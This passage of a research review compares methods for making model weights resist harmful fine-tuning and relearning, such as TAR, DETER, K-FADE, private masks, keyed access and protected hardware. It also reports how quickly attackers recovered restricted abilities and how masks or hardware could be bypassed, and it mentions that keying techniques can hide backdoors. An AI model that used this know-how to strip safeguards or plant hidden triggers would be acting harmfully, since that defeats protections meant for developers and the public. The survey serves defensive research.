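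There is good reason to expect a conflict between resisting relearning and preserving general knowledge, because a precise method leaves alone the features that harmless text depends on, and a model can use those same features to relearn the forbidden subject. TAR resists relearning much more than precise methods do, but loses much more general knowledge. Stronger settings of both TAR and gradient collision also gave more protection and did more damage.

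How much useful knowledge is lost for a given level of resistance depends on the method. At the largest size tested, DETER was harder to undo than token filtering and did less damage to biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' removable weights matched their strict filter's resistance with less harm to knowledge of related sciences. These methods all act during pretraining. The trade-off may be worse for a finished model, in which harmful and harmless knowledge already share features, but no experiment has compared the two cases directly.

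K-FADE does allow one kind of controlled adaptation. A company can save the change that K-FADE made and add it again after fine-tuning the model on a customer's data:

final weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This lowered the biology score again even after McKinney and colleagues had trained the model directly on hazardous papers, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. The customer gets an adapted model in which the hazardous knowledge stays suppressed. However, the company has to keep the weights on its own servers, because a customer who had them could skip the last step.

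### Harmless fine-tuning after protection

Few experiments have measured harmless fine-tuning, and most of those had another purpose. Hong and colleagues' CUTI-domain network performed well when fine-tuned on its intended domain, but that is the easiest case because the task stays the same. Koh and colleagues count gradient collision's lower accuracy on STL-10 as protection, but the same drop would be a defect for a student who downloaded the model for a class project.

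Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a permitted subject, economics. Economics is very different from the subjects they had restricted, so even a good result would be weak evidence about adapting the model to diagnose infections. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that its developers used to test 21 open-weight language models against nine forms of tampering. It also covers harmless fine-tuning, but as a threat, because it can remove safeguards by accident.

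*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* reports the fullest measurements. Its method is meant to hinder every unauthorised adaptation, so its results on ordinary language tasks show both how well the method protects the model and how much legitimate users lose.

The paper sets three requirements. The released model must be as capable as an ordinary one, trusted users must still be able to adapt it, and the method must work without the developer knowing in advance what anyone will train the model to do. SOPHON fails the last requirement because it needs data from the restricted domain.

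The method, private mask pre-training, trains only part of the network. During a 500-step warm-up, the developer finds the weights with the largest gradients and records their positions in a list called a mask. In the main experiments, these weights made up 70% of the network, and the other 30% kept their random starting values. An approved user receives the mask and fine-tunes the same 70%. Without the mask, anyone else also changes the other 30%, which the trained weights had adapted to.

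The main test used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table shows the average of the nine reported accuracy scores. LoRA is a common method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.4% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
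| Private mask | 42.2% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning all the weights improved the ordinary model by about 30 points and the protected one by about 17. So an unapproved user can still adapt the model, but gets a worse result. On two of the nine tasks, this fine-tuning made the protected model worse than at release. Trying three learning rates and training for longer didn't close the gap.

Approved users did at least as well as unapproved ones on every task, and much better on some. But according to the paper, the mask only partly makes up for the damage, so even approved users would be better off with an ordinary model.

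The first requirement is harder to assess because neither model had much ability to lose. Before fine-tuning, both scored about 50% on several questions with two possible answers and between 32% and 37% on questions with three, close to what guessing would give. The stated settings amount to about 164 million tokens of pretraining, less than 1% of what Glarou and Jaggi used for a model of similar size. The results also include no comparison with a network fine-tuned from random weights, so they don't show how much of the head start the mask removed.

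The accompanying theory is weaker than the experiments. It measures the gain from fine-tuning by the loss on the original pretraining text, but someone adapting the model cares about performance on the new task. For example, a model could get worse at predicting web pages and still become a good classifier of film reviews.

The scheme also depends on every approved user keeping the same secret, the mask. If one of them leaks it, the developer can't change it without pretraining the model again. The paper argues that an adapter can't work out the mask from the size of the gradients, but this assumes that the adapter doesn't know what share of the weights the mask covers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should assume that the adapter has read the paper and knows the usual share is 70%.

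The resulting model is still open-weight, since anyone can download, run and modify all of it. The developer withholds only the information needed to adapt it well, but a hospital without the mask loses as much as an attacker does.

### Keys that unlock a restricted domain

A secret can also restore access to one domain. *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (Zeng and Lu, 2022) gives the example of an application with regular users and paying members. The company wants only members to be able to use the model on some material, without having to train and store a second model.

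They used BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts came from five sources, including government documents, travel writing and fiction. For each pair of sources, they trained the model to work on one and fail on the other. Like Wang and colleagues, they pushed the features of the two sources apart. They also trained a small classifier to distinguish the sources, which needs no correct answers for the restricted texts.

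They tried two kinds of key. The prompt key is a fixed sentence that the user puts before the text. The adapter key is an extra network with 99,000 weights, about 0.09% of the model's size, which alters the input so that the model treats restricted text like permitted text. The figures below are averages over the five sources and their twenty pairings.

| Version | Intended domain | Restricted domain |
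|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Protected, no key | about 77.6% | about 36% |
| Protected, prompt key | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| Protected, adapter key | 77.9% | 74.4% |

Guessing would score about 33%. The adapter key restored almost everything, and using it on the intended domain did no harm. The prompt key restored less and lowered the score on the intended domain by about four points.

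The adapter key's success also means that the method locks the ability without removing it. An adapter that small could hardly contain the whole ability, so most of it must still be in the main network. This is fine for a service that keeps the weights private. If the company published them, someone without the key could try to recover the ability by fine-tuning, which Zeng and Lu's experiments don't cover. Similar methods for images failed to resist fine-tuning on NTLBench.

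Both keys are also easy to copy, and one member could post the prompt key online in a single line. Zeng and Lu warn that a dishonest provider could use the same technique that keys a model to hide a backdoor in it, and people who download the weights could not easily check whether they contain hidden keys besides the one they know about.

### Critical weights in protected hardware

*ProDiF* (2025) keeps a model's most critical weights in protected hardware, so a copy of the rest is incomplete. It is meant for companies whose models run where other people might copy them, either to use them without permission or to adapt them to other domains. Approved users can run the full model but can't extract the protected weights.

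This kind of hardware, called a trusted execution environment, stores data and runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine. Intel and AMD both make versions. According to *TransLinkGuard* (2024), another defence of this type, running a whole model inside one can make it up to 50 times slower, so these schemes protect only part of the model. A leaf diagnosis that normally takes a fifth of a second could take ten seconds if the whole model were protected.

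The secrecy then depends on the chip. *TransLinkGuard* assumes that everything inside the protected area is safe and leaves out side-channel attacks, which infer hidden data from indirect signs such as timing. A flaw in the hardware could expose every model it protects.

ProDiF preserves authorised use much better than authorised adaptation. Customers can't retrain the critical weights because they can't access them, so they would presumably have to ask the company to do it. It also isn't an open-weight release, because nobody outside the company has all the parameters. The leaf company might still reasonably sell a model protected this way as a device or an app, but a laboratory that wanted to inspect or modify the model would gain little from it.

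### The main methods side by side

The table below lists what legitimate users lose with each of the main methods and how well each method resisted tampering. These results don't give a reliable ranking because, as *TamperBench* points out, studies of tamper resistance use different attacks, threat models and metrics. Results can also vary widely for a single model, as they did when the strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues was trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers.

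| Method | Parameters | Loss on what the developer wanted to keep | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient collision, Koh and colleagues | 11 million | 2.0 points | 43.6% on a tenth of the source data, against 68.1% without protection |
| SOPHON, Deng and colleagues | 54 million | 3.4 points | At most 15.2% after 5,000 steps with one optimiser, but 75.6% after 12,500 with another |
| Removable weights, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Equivalent to 5% less pretraining computation | 92 million biology tokens |
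| DETER, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 0.01 higher loss on general text, 0.59 on biology | 2.09 million tokens, or about 51 steps |
| Private mask, *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* | 1.1 billion | None visible, but scores were near chance | 59.6% on harmless tasks, against 68.6% without protection |
| Document filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | No decline in general knowledge | Thousands of steps on papers, about 126 on exam questions |
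| K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues | 7 billion | 1.2 points | Nearly complete after 200 steps |
| TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues | 8 billion | 10.6 points on average | Hundreds of steps, but about 126 in one outside test |
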